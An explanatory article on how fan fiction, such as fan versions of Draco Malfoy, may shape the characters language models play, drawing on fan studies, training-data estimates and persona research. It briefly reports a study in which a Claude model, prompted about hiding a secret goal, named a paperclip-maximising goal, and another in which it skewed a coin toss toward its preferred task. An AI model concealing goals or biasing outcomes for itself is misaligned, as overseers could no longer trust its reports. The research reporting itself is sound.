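# How fan-written versions of characters affect the personas of language models

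## What is a fan version of a character, and what is a model's persona?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, work by continuing the text they receive. Many people use them for role-play, in which the user names a character from a novel or film and the chatbot answers in that character's voice. A model learns what a character is like from its training text. For a popular character, that text includes the original books, reviews, forum arguments and many stories by fans, some of whom have changed the character considerably. A model told to play the character might therefore play the original, the fans' version or a mixture of the two. This matters in practice because AI developers also try to make chatbots behave well by giving them a character to play. Few researchers have tested the effect of fan writing directly, so most of the relevant evidence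 comes from work on fiction, role-play and simulated characters in general.

Draco Malfoy, the hero's school rival in J. K. Rowling's Harry Potter novels, is a useful example because Rowling's Draco and the fans' Draco differ sharply.

### Canon, fanon and the two Dracos

A character's canon is the set of works that readers treat as authoritative. Draco's canon includes at least Rowling's seven novels. The *Draco Malfoy* entry in Fanlore, an encyclopaedia that fans write about their own communities, describes the canon Draco as a spoiled rich boy, a bully and a coward, proud of his "pure" wizarding blood and contemptuous of people without it. *Imagining Virtual Community* (DeDominicis, 2015), a sociology thesis on online fans, adds that he always loses to Harry.

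Fan fiction is stories fans write using existing characters, settings or real people. A fan's story in which Draco turns against his family and joins Harry's side is fan fiction. A story about Tom Felton, who played Draco in the films, would be real-person fiction, which is fan fiction about living or historical people. Anna Todd's *After* began in 2013 as real-person fiction about the boy band One Direction and later became a series of novels with the names changed.

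Fans also fill gaps in canon. Rowling's Draco likes his Potions class, for example, and a reader might conclude that he is a gifted student. Fans call one person's interpretation a headcanon. If the community comes to accept it widely, it becomes fanon, even though canon does not contain it. Fanon sometimes contradicts canon outright, as Busse and Hellekson (2006) point out in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection of essays on fan fiction. A fan version of a character is the character as fan writing usually portrays it, where this differs from canon.

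Fan versions of Draco vary a good deal. One familiar version is witty, vain and seductive, and wears leather trousers. Another is a haughty "Ice Prince" with an entourage. In other stories Draco is the victim of an abusive father, a repentant spy, or a killer with fewer scruples than Rowling gave him. DeDominicis treats the fan Draco as the sum of all these inventions, which borrow from one another.

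*Capturing Differences in Character Representations Between Communities* (Kang, 2024) compares the Harry Potter novels with 35,836 English-language stories from the fan fiction site Archive of Our Own and a year of posts and comments on the Reddit forum r/HarryPotter. Draco is the ninth most mentioned character in the novels and the second most mentioned in the stories. Kang also trained a separate word-embedding model on each source. Such a model represents each word as a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. Kang used these numbers to rank characters by how close their names were to words for cruelty or kindness, ugliness or beauty. Draco ranked 14 places closer to kindness in the stories than on the forum, and 40 places closer to beauty. These two figures compare fan communities with each other, not with Rowling's novels, but they suggest that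 fans who write stories imagine him differently from fans who argue on a forum. Stories that pair Draco romantically with Harry also describe him in words closer to weakness and submissiveness than stories that pair him with Hermione.

### How a trait becomes fanon

A trait usually spreads among fan writers by imitation. A fan essayist whom DeDominicis quotes gives roughly this example: one writer makes a character addicted to chocolate, another thinks it fits and puts it in her own story, a third picks it up from her, and so on.

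Draco's leather trousers took this route. Between 2000 and 2006, a fan writing as Cassandra Claire posted three linked novels about him, totalling about 895,000 words. Fanlore's *The Draco Trilogy* traces the trousers to a famous scene in the second novel. The Daily Dot credits the series with the picture of Draco as a beautiful, anguished antihero, though the series probably built on an earlier fan version of him. A fan quoted by Fanlore wrote in 2004 that the trilogy made that version famous and gave him his most recognisable traits. According to DeDominicis, other writers then copied the trousers so often that they became a cliché and finally a standing joke.

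Once enough fan writers have copied a trait, readers come to expect it. While waiting for Rowling's fifth novel, one fan worried in a post that readers would soon have trouble telling Rowling's characters from Claire's. The worry had some basis, since DeDominicis found that devoted Draco fans could be shocked when a new book presented him as a plain villain. *Life After Canon*, a University of Victoria study of stories about Draco and Hermione, goes further, concluding that fanon effectively replaces canon in that community's imagination. This conclusion rests on three stories and concerns readers who sought them out, so it may not hold for people who only know the books.

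Writers can also pass on fanon without realising it. Fanlore's *Fanon* gives an example from fan fiction about the British television series *Blake's 7*. A fan named Ann O'Neill had given the character Kerr Avon an allergy to interrogation drugs. Another fan, Susan R. Matthews, used the allergy in her own story because she thought it came from a broadcast episode, and was embarrassed to learn that it hadn't. In the fandom of *The Sentinel*, an American series, writers commonly made Blair Sandburg a lifelong vegetarian, although several episodes show otherwise. Some readers even call a story "out of character" when it agrees with canon and contradicts only fanon.

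If people who have seen the episodes can confuse the fan version of a character with the show's version, a language model trained on both kinds of text might too. This is an inference, and only tests on models can show whether it is true.

### Which Draco is the original?

Canon is less fixed than the definition suggests. Busse and Hellekson doubt that fans can often agree completely on what it contains. They note that the canon of *The Lord of the Rings* may or may not include Tolkien's supplementary writings, the 1978 animated film and Peter Jackson's films. Owners can also change what counts as canon later, as Lucasfilm did in 2014 when it removed most of the existing *Star Wars* novels and comics from the official story.

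Draco has the same problem on a smaller scale. MuggleNet's *Defending Draco*, an essay on a Harry Potter fan site, attributes much of the admiration for him to Felton's looks in the films, which are official adaptations, not fan works. Time reported that in a 2014 essay on Draco, Rowling recalled telling readers that he was "not concealing a heart of gold under all that sneering". But according to DeDominicis, many fans do not count statements that an author makes outside the published story.

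Researchers use the term "character fidelity" for how closely a portrayal matches a stated reference. The result of testing a chatbot's Draco therefore depends on whether the reference is the novels, the films or the author's commentary. If he seems more attractive than he is in the novels, the films may explain it without any influence from fan fiction.

### How a chatbot gets its character

Developers build a chatbot in two main stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model receives the beginning of a document, such as a news article, a chapter of a novel or a forum thread, and predicts what comes next. It assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the developers have a base model, which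 can plausibly continue almost any kind of document but has no settled manner of its own.

To predict a story well, a model has to keep track of the people in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Claude's developer, Anthropic, illustrates this with a passage that a base model of Claude completed. Linda asks a former colleague, David, for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job, and he gives her a lukewarm one. Writing this requires some representation of what David wants and what Linda does not know. The paper uses "persona" to mean a character that a model learns to simulate. Personas can be based on real people, fictional characters or AI systems. By the same reasoning, a base model that can continue both a chapter by Rowling and a chapter by Claire must have learned something about each writer's Draco.

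A base model can already serve as a crude chatbot. Developers give it a transcript of a conversation between a user and an "Assistant", and it writes the Assistant's next line. In 2021 Askell and colleagues did this by putting fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's request.

The second stage, post-training, makes this helpfulness more dependable. Developers use many such conversations to adjust the model so that accurate, helpful and thoughtful replies become more likely, and harmful or inaccurate ones less likely. The resulting default persona is the Assistant. Marks and colleagues distinguish the Assistant from the model, comparing the model to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story. Users mostly interact with the character.

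### The persona selection model

The persona selection model is the theory that a language model learns to simulate a wide range of characters during pretraining, and that post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant. According to the theory, the Assistant's traits largely explain how the resulting chatbot behaves.

This gives a way to predict what training will do. One asks what sort of character would give this reply to this request, and expects the Assistant to become more like that character. Marks and colleagues apply this to an odd result in which a model trained on archaic bird names later stated that the United States has 38 states. The two are unrelated except that a person from the nineteenth century might well say both.

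Marks and colleagues also give an example in which fiction seems to influence the Assistant. They began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing a secret goal, and left the goal blank. The model filled in making paperclips, a stock goal in stories about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that post-training would have encouraged that goal, and think the model took it from AI characters in its pretraining text. However, the prompt strongly suggested a villain, so the example is better evidence of where the model gets its material than of what the Assistant is normally like.

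Marks and colleagues credit the general idea to Andreas (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus (2022), Hubinger and colleagues (2023), Shanahan and colleagues (2023), Byrnes (2024), and the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2025).

Nor are they sure how complete the theory is. They set out a range of views about what else might be at work:

- On the "operating system" view, the model is a neutral simulator, and any goals in the chatbot's behaviour belong to the Assistant.
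- On the "shoggoth" view, which takes its name from a fictional monster, the model has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask.
- The "router" view lies in between: post-training may create a simple mechanism that switches between personas to serve some end, such as keeping users engaged, that no single persona has.

One experiment by Marks and colleagues is evidence against the purest form of the operating system view. They wrote a user's message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it likes or a task it dislikes, depending on a coin toss, and had the model continue the message at the point where the user announces the result. In one version, the model gave the outcome that led to the preferred task a probability of 88%, and the other outcome 1%. The base model typically gave each outcome a probability near 50%. So post-training had changed what the model wrote even when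 it was writing the user's words rather than the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues think several of the views are compatible with this result, for instance if the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes. They expect that much heavier post-training could weaken the theory, though they had not noticed this happening in 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

The possibility of leakage matters for role-play. When a user asks a chatbot to play Draco, the model might simulate Draco much as a base model would, or it might simulate the Assistant imitating him. Because the Assistant is polite and helpful, its imitation could be kinder than Rowling's Draco even if the model had never been trained on fan fiction.

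### Knowing, playing and being changed

It helps to keep three questions apart, since evidence on one is easily mistaken for evidence on another.

A model has learned the fan version of Draco, the one in leather trousers, if it can describe him or convincingly continue a fan story about him. This is not a problem. A scholar of fan fiction also knows both the fan version and the original, and a model needs knowledge of both to tell them apart.

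To test whether a model plays the fan version of Draco Malfoy by default, a researcher has to ask for the character without specifying a version and compare the answers with a stated canon. The researcher also has to rule out other sources of a gentler Draco, including the films and the Assistant's usual politeness.

Such text might also affect the Assistant in conversations where nobody has mentioned Draco. This is possible under the persona selection model because the Assistant draws on characters from pretraining, which is why Marks and colleagues favour adding stories about admirable AIs to the training data. But a story about an AI is more obviously relevant to the Assistant than one about a schoolboy wizard. A model could play the fans' Draco in every detail whenever a user asked, and still behave no differently when the next user wants help with a tax return.

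## How much fan writing do models learn from, and how does it differ from the originals?

The companies behind the leading chatbots do not publish their training text, so outsiders cannot count the fan writing in it. *What's in My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) reports that the developers of GPT-4 and PaLM-2 had revealed little about the sources, size or contents of their data. Outsiders can still estimate how much fan writing exists and look at the open collections of training text that some developers have shared. For Harry Potter, the fan stories on a single website are probably more than a thousand times as long as the seven novels, but it is much less certain how many of those stories are in a given model's training text.

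### The size of the archives

Archive of Our Own had 6,598 works when it opened to the public in 2009, according to the Organization for Transformative Works (2026), the non-profit that runs it. By mid-2026 the archive had 17.88 million works in more than 79,000 fandoms. Some of these are drawings, playlists or recordings, so the number of stories is lower.

Word counts are harder to find, but Gizmodo's *Chatbots Have Stolen Fanfiction From a Gift Culture*, a 2023 article by a fan writer, gives 32 billion words for 2019, when the archive had about five million works. English Wikipedia had 4.2 billion words when the article appeared. The 2019 figures give an average of 6,400 words per work, and if that average still holds, the archive now contains about 114 billion words.

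*Beyond Canonical Texts* (Milli and Bamman, 2016) studied 55 billion tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) from FanFiction.net, an older archive. Some writers post the same story on both sites, so adding the two totals would count those stories twice.

Milli and Bamman's collection is more than a third the size of C4, the collection of web pages on which Google trained its T5 model. C4 has 154 billion tokens by Elazar and colleagues' count. Later training collections are much bigger, and Milli and Bamman's 55 billion tokens are only 2% of the 2.7 trillion in the English part of mC4, a successor to C4.

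### Harry Potter in words

Language models have far more text about Draco Malfoy available from fans than from Rowling. Rowling's seven Harry Potter novels come to a little over a million words. The fan stories are harder to measure, but *Admiration and Frustration*, a 2024 paper from Aarhus University by Jacobsen and Kristensen-McLachlan, draws on 224,039 English-language Harry Potter stories from Archive of Our Own, excluding crossovers with other fandoms and stories shorter than 600 words.

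The total word count depends on the average story length, which could be as low as 600 words because the study excluded shorter stories. The archive-wide average is 6,400 words, but this may be too low because it includes drawings and very short pieces. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) cites Vadde and So (2024), literary scholars who studied the archive, for an average of about 20,000 words per Harry Potter story. The same passage gives an average of 197,000 words per Harry Potter novel, which would make the series nearly 1.4 million words long, so both averages may be too high.

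| Assumed average length | Total fan text | Multiple of the novels |
|---|---|---|
| 600 words | 134 million words | about 130 |
| 6,400 words | 1.4 billion words | about 1,400 |
| 20,000 words | 4.5 billion words | about 4,500 |

Even the figure in the first row, which is certainly too low, means there is far more fan writing than writing by Rowling. The figures cover only stories from one archive in one language, up to January 2024.

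Single fan works can also be very long. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, is about 660,000 words long, well over half the length of the original series. In his version, an Oxford professor has raised Harry and taught him science, and Harry starts teaching Draco the scientific method. Cassandra Claire's Draco trilogy is 895,000 words long. Together, these two fan works are longer than Rowling's seven novels.

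Comparing fan stories only with the novels leaves out everything else people write about Harry Potter. In the one year Kang studied, users of the r/HarryPotter forum wrote 48,952 posts and 661,602 comments, many of them about what happens in the books. People also write reviews, school essays and fan-edited encyclopaedias, and a model's training data may include the novels many times, in copies and quotations. So there is far more text in fan stories than in the novels, but there may not be more than in all the writing that describes the canon Draco. Whether a model playing Draco follows the more common version is a separate question, which depends on how training turns frequency into behaviour.

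### What reaches the training data

Much web text reaches language models through Common Crawl, a non-profit that has copied web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. Gizmodo claims that most or all of the 32 billion words on Archive of Our Own in 2019 were in the Common Crawl data that OpenAI used, and that most large language models were therefore trained on at least that much fan fiction. Gizmodo infers this from the fact that crawlers could reach the site, without counting the fan fiction in the data.

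C4, the one open collection that allows a rough check, suggests a much smaller amount. It has 365 million pages, all from Common Crawl. Elazar and colleagues found that the largest single source, the New York Times website, supplied less than 0.05% of them, so no fan archive can have supplied more than about 182,000 pages. If each page held 6,400 words, that would be 1.2 billion words, or less than 4% of what Archive of Our Own held in 2019. A developer who kept more of Common Crawl than C4 does would get more fan fiction.

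*Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* (Hagar and Bandy, 2025) provides site-by-site statistics for 96 Common Crawl snapshots, along with the web addresses in C4 and two other training collections. Researchers could use these to get better counts of fan writing by checking how many pages of each fan archive the crawler collected and how many the collections' makers kept.

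Three things may reduce the amount of fan writing between the archive and the model.

Archive of Our Own blocked Common Crawl in December 2022 and limits how fast any program can download stories. In *FICSIM*, Johnson, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) relied on the block to build a test set of stories that models were unlikely to have seen. They chose only stories begun and finished after the block, but they warn that this doesn't guarantee that models haven't seen them. Other crawlers exist, and the block does not remove what Common Crawl had already collected. The archive had about 11 million works by 2023, so well over half of its current works were online around the time of the block or earlier.

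Developers often delete repeated documents from training data, a step called deduplication. Elazar and colleagues found that about half the documents in RedPajama, an open collection that imitates the training data of Meta's first LLaMA model, are exact duplicates. Deleting exact duplicates would remove extra copies of Rowling's novels and of any one fan story, but it would leave a thousand different stories in which Draco wears leather trousers. It may therefore shift the balance from canon towards fanon, because fans describe the same trait in new words each time.

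Many fan stories are sexually explicit, and a developer who filters out explicit pages will lose them. Jacobsen and Kristensen-McLachlan's *Beyond Style*, a 2025 review of computational work on fan fiction, reports that explicit stories differ significantly in style from stories for general audiences in the same fandom. After filtering, a model might learn mostly from the tamer stories, and so from a somewhat different fan version of Draco Malfoy.

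### The Omegaverse test

In 2023 the journalist Rose Eveleth found a way to check for fan fiction in a model without seeing its training data. Eveleth's report in *Wired* covered Sudowrite, a program for fiction writers that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3, and the Omegaverse, a fan genre whose characters have a second gender on top of the usual one. Yang and Pianzola's *Exploring the Evolution of Gender Power Difference through the Omegaverse Trope* lists three of these second genders, Alpha, Beta and Omega. Stories use them to explore power between the sexes or between lovers. The genre developed in online fan fiction and has its own vocabulary for the characters' bodies and bonds.

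The test relies on that vocabulary. The Mary Sue quotes Eveleth as saying that the terms occur "within fan fiction and nowhere else", so a program that uses them correctly must have learned them from fan fiction. When prompted, Sudowrite produced recognisable Omegaverse stories. A company representative told Gizmodo that Sudowrite used OpenAI's models and some of its own, and that the training text came from the web between 2011 and 2019.

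"Nowhere else" is a little too strong. According to *How Omegaverse Came to Dominate Fanfiction*, a post on Henry Jenkins's blog, the genre had reached commercial romance publishing, the New York Times and TikTok by March 2023, and one TikTok video explaining a term had more than two million views. Text from 2019 or earlier would predate some of this attention, and fan fiction is still by far the most likely source, so the test is good evidence that the model had seen fan writing of some kind.

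The test cannot show how much fan fiction a model was trained on. A model can learn a distinctive word from a fairly small number of documents, especially if they use it constantly and explain it. Gizmodo concludes that Sudowrite could have written such stories only after training on an overwhelming quantity of fan fiction, but the test cannot distinguish a million stories from a few thousand. It also doesn't show that fan fiction influenced anything else the model writes, since a model can learn the genre without playing Draco any differently.

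### Who gets the attention

Computational studies find that fan stories differ from canon, most clearly in which characters they focus on. Without such differences, the quantity of fan fiction would hardly matter. Milli and Bamman found that fan fiction gives more attention to secondary characters and to women than the originals do.

Kang found a similar shift in Harry Potter by counting how often the novels, fan stories and the r/HarryPotter forum mention each character by name, treating nicknames such as "Padfoot" for Sirius Black as the same person. Draco rises from ninth place in the novels to second in the stories, while Albus Dumbledore and Rubeus Hagrid, fourth and sixth in the novels, drop out of the top ten. Hermione Granger is the only woman in the novels' top ten, and in the stories Ginny Weasley and Lily Potter join her. On the forum, Voldemort comes second and Draco eighth. Kang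 measured the overall difference with Cramér's V, which would be 0 if all three sources mentioned the characters in the same proportions and 1 if knowing the source told you exactly which character was being mentioned. The result was 0.209, which Kang calls moderate.

Only some minor characters become more prominent in fan stories. Kang also drew a network for each source, linking characters who appeared in the same paragraph. In the novels, the main characters connect groups that otherwise have little contact. They mostly lose that role in the stories, which concentrate on relationships within a small cast. Brottrager and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in German Harry Potter stories, where the main characters appeared together less often than in the books and minor characters gained prominence by appearing beside a main one. Jacobsen and Kristensen-McLachlan suggest in their review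 that the popularity of particular relationships may drive the whole pattern. If so, Draco is prominent because so many fans want to write about him and Harry.

The balance between fan text and canon that a language model learns from varies by character. Draco appears in a large share of the fan stories but gets only modest space in the novels, while the imbalance is smaller for Hagrid. If quantity matters at all, a fan version of Draco is more likely to crowd out the original than a fan version of Hagrid is.

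### Traits and relationships

Personality is harder to measure than the attention a character gets, so the evidence on it is weaker. Kang found that Draco is closer to kindness and beauty in the stories than on the forum, but that doesn't show which community is closer to Rowling. Kang did make one comparison with the novels, for 57 characters, by checking how closely each name's word embedding in the novels matched its embedding in each community. Neither the stories nor the forum was consistently closer to the novels. This is mildly surprising, since one might expect people who argue about the books to stick to them. But the method is also affected by differences between kinds of text, because people use "Draco" in different sentences when they write a comment than when they write a scene, whatever they think of him.

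The same community can also write one character in two ways. Draco, for example, is weaker and more submissive in stories that pair him with Harry than in stories that pair him with Hermione. Kang scored descriptions of him on scales where lower numbers mean weaker or more submissive. Strength averaged −0.15 in the Harry stories and −0.02 in the Hermione stories, while dominance averaged −0.18 and −0.06. Each gap is about one standard deviation, a large difference. However, Kang scored only descriptions that were unusually common in one pairing compared with the other, which exaggerates the contrast. Someone reading a random story of each kind would probably notice less difference.

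Other studies disagree about what fans do with gender. Vadde and So found that characters in Harry Potter fan fiction are significantly more likely to be men than the novels' major characters are, which seems to conflict with Milli and Bamman's finding about women. The difference may come from the archives, since Milli and Bamman used FanFiction.net and Vadde and So used Archive of Our Own. Schmidt and colleagues (2024) compared German-language stories on two sites and found that men made up about 60% of character names on Fanfiktion.de and over 70% on Archive of Our Own, where romances between men were the most common kind. Fast and colleagues (2016) studied 600,000 amateur stories on Wattpad, about 230,000 of them fan fiction. Men in these stories tended to be strong and dominant, unlike the submissive Draco of some Archive of Our Own romances, and women tended to be weak and hysterical.

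A character rarely has only one fan version. Different sites, languages and romantic pairings may each have their own, though fans can settle on a version over time. Yang and Pianzola studied eight popular couples in Omegaverse stories and found that writers' portrayals of the power between the partners grew more alike over the years. The convergence they measured resembles the imitation that spreads fanon.

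Because fan versions of Draco vary, a researcher testing whether a chatbot plays "the fan Draco" has to specify which one. Some versions are gentle and others murderous, so a test that looked only for gentleness would miss the murderous ones. A model trained on all of them might produce an average that no fan community would recognise, or it might play whichever version best fitted the user's opening line.

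### Style

The prose of fan stories does not distinguish them from the originals. To compare the two, Jacobsen and Kristensen-McLachlan added stories about *The Lord of the Rings* and *Percy Jackson*, a children's fantasy series by Rick Riordan, to the Harry Potter ones, for a total of 254,385. They analysed the middle 500 words of each story. From the original novels they took 500 words in every 5,000, which produced 355 samples.

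They scored every passage on six scales devised by the linguist Douglas Biber, who groups grammatical features by their function in a text. For instance, frequent past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns raise a passage's score for narrative. Contractions and the words "I" and "you" raise its score for what Biber calls involved language, the kind people use in conversation.

Fan stories did not differ significantly from the originals on any of the six scales. Writing about *The Lord of the Rings* was the most narrative and writing about *Percy Jackson* the least. Jacobsen and Kristensen-McLachlan suggest that fans imitate the author they love.

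Fan fiction may well match the originals in style. Nobody has shown a difference, but the study could have missed a sizeable one. Only three authors, Tolkien, Rowling and Riordan, wrote the originals, so it is hard to separate what is typical of canon from their individual styles. On the narrative scale, the estimated gap between fan fiction and canon was 0.58 points with a standard error of 1.2, so a true gap of nearly 3 points would be compatible with the data. The gap between *The Lord of the Rings* and *Percy Jackson*, which the study detected easily, was only 0.7 points.

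Jacobsen and Kristensen-McLachlan also report that fans prefer less narrative and more interaction between characters. This finding comes from a separate analysis of which fan stories readers like, though people sometimes take it as a description of how fan fiction differs from canon. The researchers divided each story's likes by its visits. If readers liked one Harry Potter story on 5% of visits and another on 15%, the second would on average score 1.3 points higher for involved language and about half a point lower for narrative. For *The Lord of the Rings* the narrative effect was a third as strong, and for *Percy Jackson* it disappeared. The researchers inferred interaction from conversational grammar and did not count how often characters talk to or touch one another. Dividing likes by visits also penalises stories that people reread, because a reader can visit many times but like only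 once.

Zadeh and colleagues (2022) studied plot instead of grammar and found that, in the five largest book fandoms, the emotional ups and downs of the more popular stories were less like those of the original books. Together, these studies suggest that fans write in something like the author's voice but favor stories whose plots depart from the original.

If a fan story can sound like Rowling and still change who Draco is, so can a chatbot, and a judge who checks only the voice may approve a Draco whose motives are wrong. Automated judges could be especially prone to this mistake. Johnson and colleagues used a range of embedding models, programs that turn whole texts into numbers for comparison, to rate how similar long fan stories were in plot, theme, character and other respects. The ratings depended too heavily on surface features such as the author's style.

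### Role-play chats as a new source

Until recently, people wrote nearly all fan fiction, but chatbots now produce a great deal too. Gupta and colleagues examined 573,453 English conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. The Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, collected them by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 to anyone who agreed to have their conversations published.

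Gupta and colleagues used another language model to classify whether the user was asking for fiction, based on the opening exchanges of each conversation. They checked its labels against 300 conversations they had labelled themselves. When the model labelled a conversation as fan fiction, it was right 94% of the time, and it found 85% of the fan fiction in that sample. It classified 34% of all conversations as involving fiction, and about half of those, or 95,450, as fan fiction.

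Two per cent of the fiction users produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. When Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell from 34% to 7.1%. The most prolific user started nearly the same scene from *Doki Doki Literature Club!*, a 2017 video game, thousands of times. WildChat also attracted people who wanted a free chatbot without an account, and they may not resemble chatbot users in general. The dataset shows that some people generate fan fiction in bulk, but it's a poor guide to how common this is.

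In these chats the user often specifies the changes. One user asked for two heroes of the video game *Persona 4* to reveal that they were evil and devoted to each other, and supplied a long list of traits for each. GPT-4 wrote the scene, correctly setting it in the game's food court with the heroes' friends looking on. The model evidently knew the game well and changed the characters because the user told it to. Such a chat provides little evidence of which version the model would have played without such instructions.

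The same caution applies to Character.AI, a site where users create chatbots for others to talk to. Lee and Joseph (2025), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, collected 2.1 million English "greetings", the opening messages that creators write for their characters. A strict measure linked 25.5% of the greetings to an identifiable fandom, and a looser one, which accepted any single name that occurs in a fandom, linked 53.8%. Characters with some link to a fandom had 22.3 billion chats. Animated series accounted for 39% of those chats, and about 2.2 billion were with imitations of real people, such as athletes, YouTube stars and Korean pop singers.

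A greeting is a short piece of fan writing. It introduces the character and the situation to the model, and it may make the user the character's girlfriend or rival. Lee and Joseph found that greetings often cast the user as weaker and more feminine than the other people in the scene. If a Character.AI Draco acts like a jealous boyfriend, the greeting is the first place to look for the reason.

Chats like these could end up in the training data of later models, and WildChat is already public. Users also turn Character.AI transcripts into fan fiction, according to Ellipsus, a company that makes writing software. Fansplaining's *Heated Rivalry is at the Center of Fanfic's AI Reckoning* reports that an anonymous document in June 2026 described a way to spot text pasted straight from Claude and pointed to many fan stories containing it. Some writers on Archive of Our Own label their stories as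 AI-generated, but others evidently do not.

WildChat contains relatively little fan fiction. The average reply was 385 words, so one reply from each fan fiction conversation would total about 37 million words, roughly a thousandth of what Archive of Our Own held in 2019. Much of it is repetition that deduplication might remove. Among the ten heaviest users, 85% of fiction requests were near-copies of earlier ones. Commercial sites must hold far more, but it is unknown how much of it developers train on.

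When chatbot text gets into the fan archives, it is harder to tell where a fan version of a character comes from. A chatbot's Draco may be gentle because fans wrote him that way, or because the Assistant is polite. If someone posts a story with that Draco, later models trained on the archive will learn from it along with the other stories.

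## How could fan writing change the character a model plays?

A language model continues documents, and a character's name is a clue to the kind of document it is continuing. "Draco Malfoy" could come from a Rowling novel, an encyclopaedia entry, a school essay or a fan romance, and each portrays him differently. If the model gives more weight to the kinds of document that fit the prompt, and most documents about Draco are fan stories, its Draco may be more like the fans' version.

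### From a name to a trait

Suppose a user asks a model to continue a scene in which Draco has just hexed a younger boy. In a Rowling novel he would probably sneer, while in many fan stories he would feel ashamed. What the model writes depends on which version of Draco the text so far suggests and on what that version would do. As a formula:

P(trait | context) = Σ P(v | context) × P(trait | v), summed over every version v

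The context is all the text the model has received. P(v | context) is the weight the model gives to one version of the character in that context, and the weights add up to 1. P(trait | v) is how often the trait appears in that version. The model multiplies these two numbers for each version and adds the results.

*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same formula for a model trained on Wikipedia and Reddit. The model must infer from the context which site to imitate, so a few Reddit-style sentences could put it into a "Reddit mode". The idea goes back at least to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), which showed that a model can infer a hidden concept from its prompt if its training text came from a mixture of sources.

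### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose Draco has only two versions, fan and canon, and the training data holds nine times as much fan text as canon text. Draco shows remorse in 70% of fan scenes and 10% of canon scenes. If the prompt contains only his name, and the weights match the amounts of text, the chance of remorse is:

0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.64, or 64%

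Now suppose the user pastes in a passage that is 50 times as likely to occur in canon text as in fan text. The odds were 9 to 1 in favour of the fan version, and the passage changes them to 9 to 50. The fan version's weight falls to 9/59, about 15%, and the chance of remorse falls to about 19%.

The same sum works for other starting odds, and for a clue that favours the fan version by 50 to 1:

| Starting odds, fan to canon | Name alone | With the canon passage | With the fan clue |
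|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 64% | 19% | 70% |
| 1 to 1 | 40% | 11% | 69% |
| 1 to 9 | 16% | 10% | 61% |

The amount of fan writing matters most when the prompt gives little beyond the character's name. With the name alone, the chance of remorse ranges from 16% to 64%, but the starting odds matter much less once the prompt includes a strong clue for or against remorse. A test for fan influence should therefore use only the name. Real users often add more. In the fiction conversations that Gupta and colleagues studied, the median opening message was 103 words.

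These percentages are averages over many scenes, but within a single conversation the model can settle on one version. Its own sentences become part of the context, so they also count as clues. If the odds start at 9 to 1 in favor of the fan version, one remorseful scene raises them to 63 to 1, which makes the chance of remorse in the next scene 69%. One scene without remorse instead lowers the odds to 3 to 1 and makes that chance 55%.

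### How far the formula can be trusted

The formula is a simplification. It treats the versions of a character as separate, although fans have written dozens of Dracos with no clear boundaries between them. It also assumes that the context affects the trait only by indicating which version is present, but any Draco is more likely to show remorse at a funeral than at a school sports match. Castillo and colleagues avoid this second problem by keeping the context in both terms, which makes their formula true by the rules of probability but means it predicts less. A model doesn't necessarily compute this sum internally, and one can test only whether it behaves as if it did.

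Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, ran such a test with personas. They used a small chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and five personas it would not normally adopt, including a psychopath, a narcissist and someone who believes life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a given statement. The researchers put up to 128 questions in the prompt, each answered as the persona would, then measured how likely the model was to answer the next one the same way.

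As the model saw more examples, the probability that it adopted the persona rose slowly, then steeply, and then levelled off. This is roughly what happens when each example multiplies the odds of a persona, except that later examples counted for less than earlier ones. Bigelow and colleagues also tried activation steering, which means adding a direction to a model's internal activity while it runs. Steering changed how many examples the model needed before it switched persona, just as changing the starting odds would. A formula combining the two effects predicted the model's probabilities with a correlation of 0.98 on data not used to fit it.

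This is good evidence that a prompt works like evidence about who is speaking. However, the model chose only between a persona and its opposite each time, and the formula fitted averages better than individual responses. The model also never played a named character in this experiment, and choosing among dozens of versions of Draco is a harder problem.

### Why the weights need not follow word counts

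In the worked example, nine times as much fan text gives the fan version nine times the weight. There are several reasons to doubt this assumption.

Repetition in the training data can help canon keep its influence over the character. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has memorised the first Harry Potter novel so thoroughly that it can reproduce the whole book. Fan stories contain far more text in total than the novel, but no single story is likely to appear in the training data as many times. Memorisation probably helps canon most when the prompt resembles a passage in the book. If the user asks for Draco working in a coffee shop, no passage fits, and the model has to draw on something more general than the memorised text.

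Filtering can push the weights either way, since deleting duplicates tends to favour fan stories and deleting explicit pages removes many of them.

Style also affects what a model learns. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and wrote conflicting biographies of each. For example, a biography in the style of a newspaper might say a woman was born in Nanjing, while one in the style of a novel might say Paris. The researchers trained LLaMA2-7B on equal numbers of both. Afterwards, the model gave the newspaper version a higher probability in about 64% of tests. The result was much the same when the test questions were worded like a novel, so it wasn't caused by the questions sounding like a newspaper. Details from correctly spelled biographies also got a higher probability than those from misspelled ones in about 60% of tests.

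Li and colleagues think models learn which styles tend to agree with the rest of their training data. To test this, they added neutral biographies of some of the people, which agreed with the novel-style version nine times as often as with the newspaper version. The model then favoured novel-style facts about other people too. When the neutral biographies agreed with both styles equally often, the preference disappeared.

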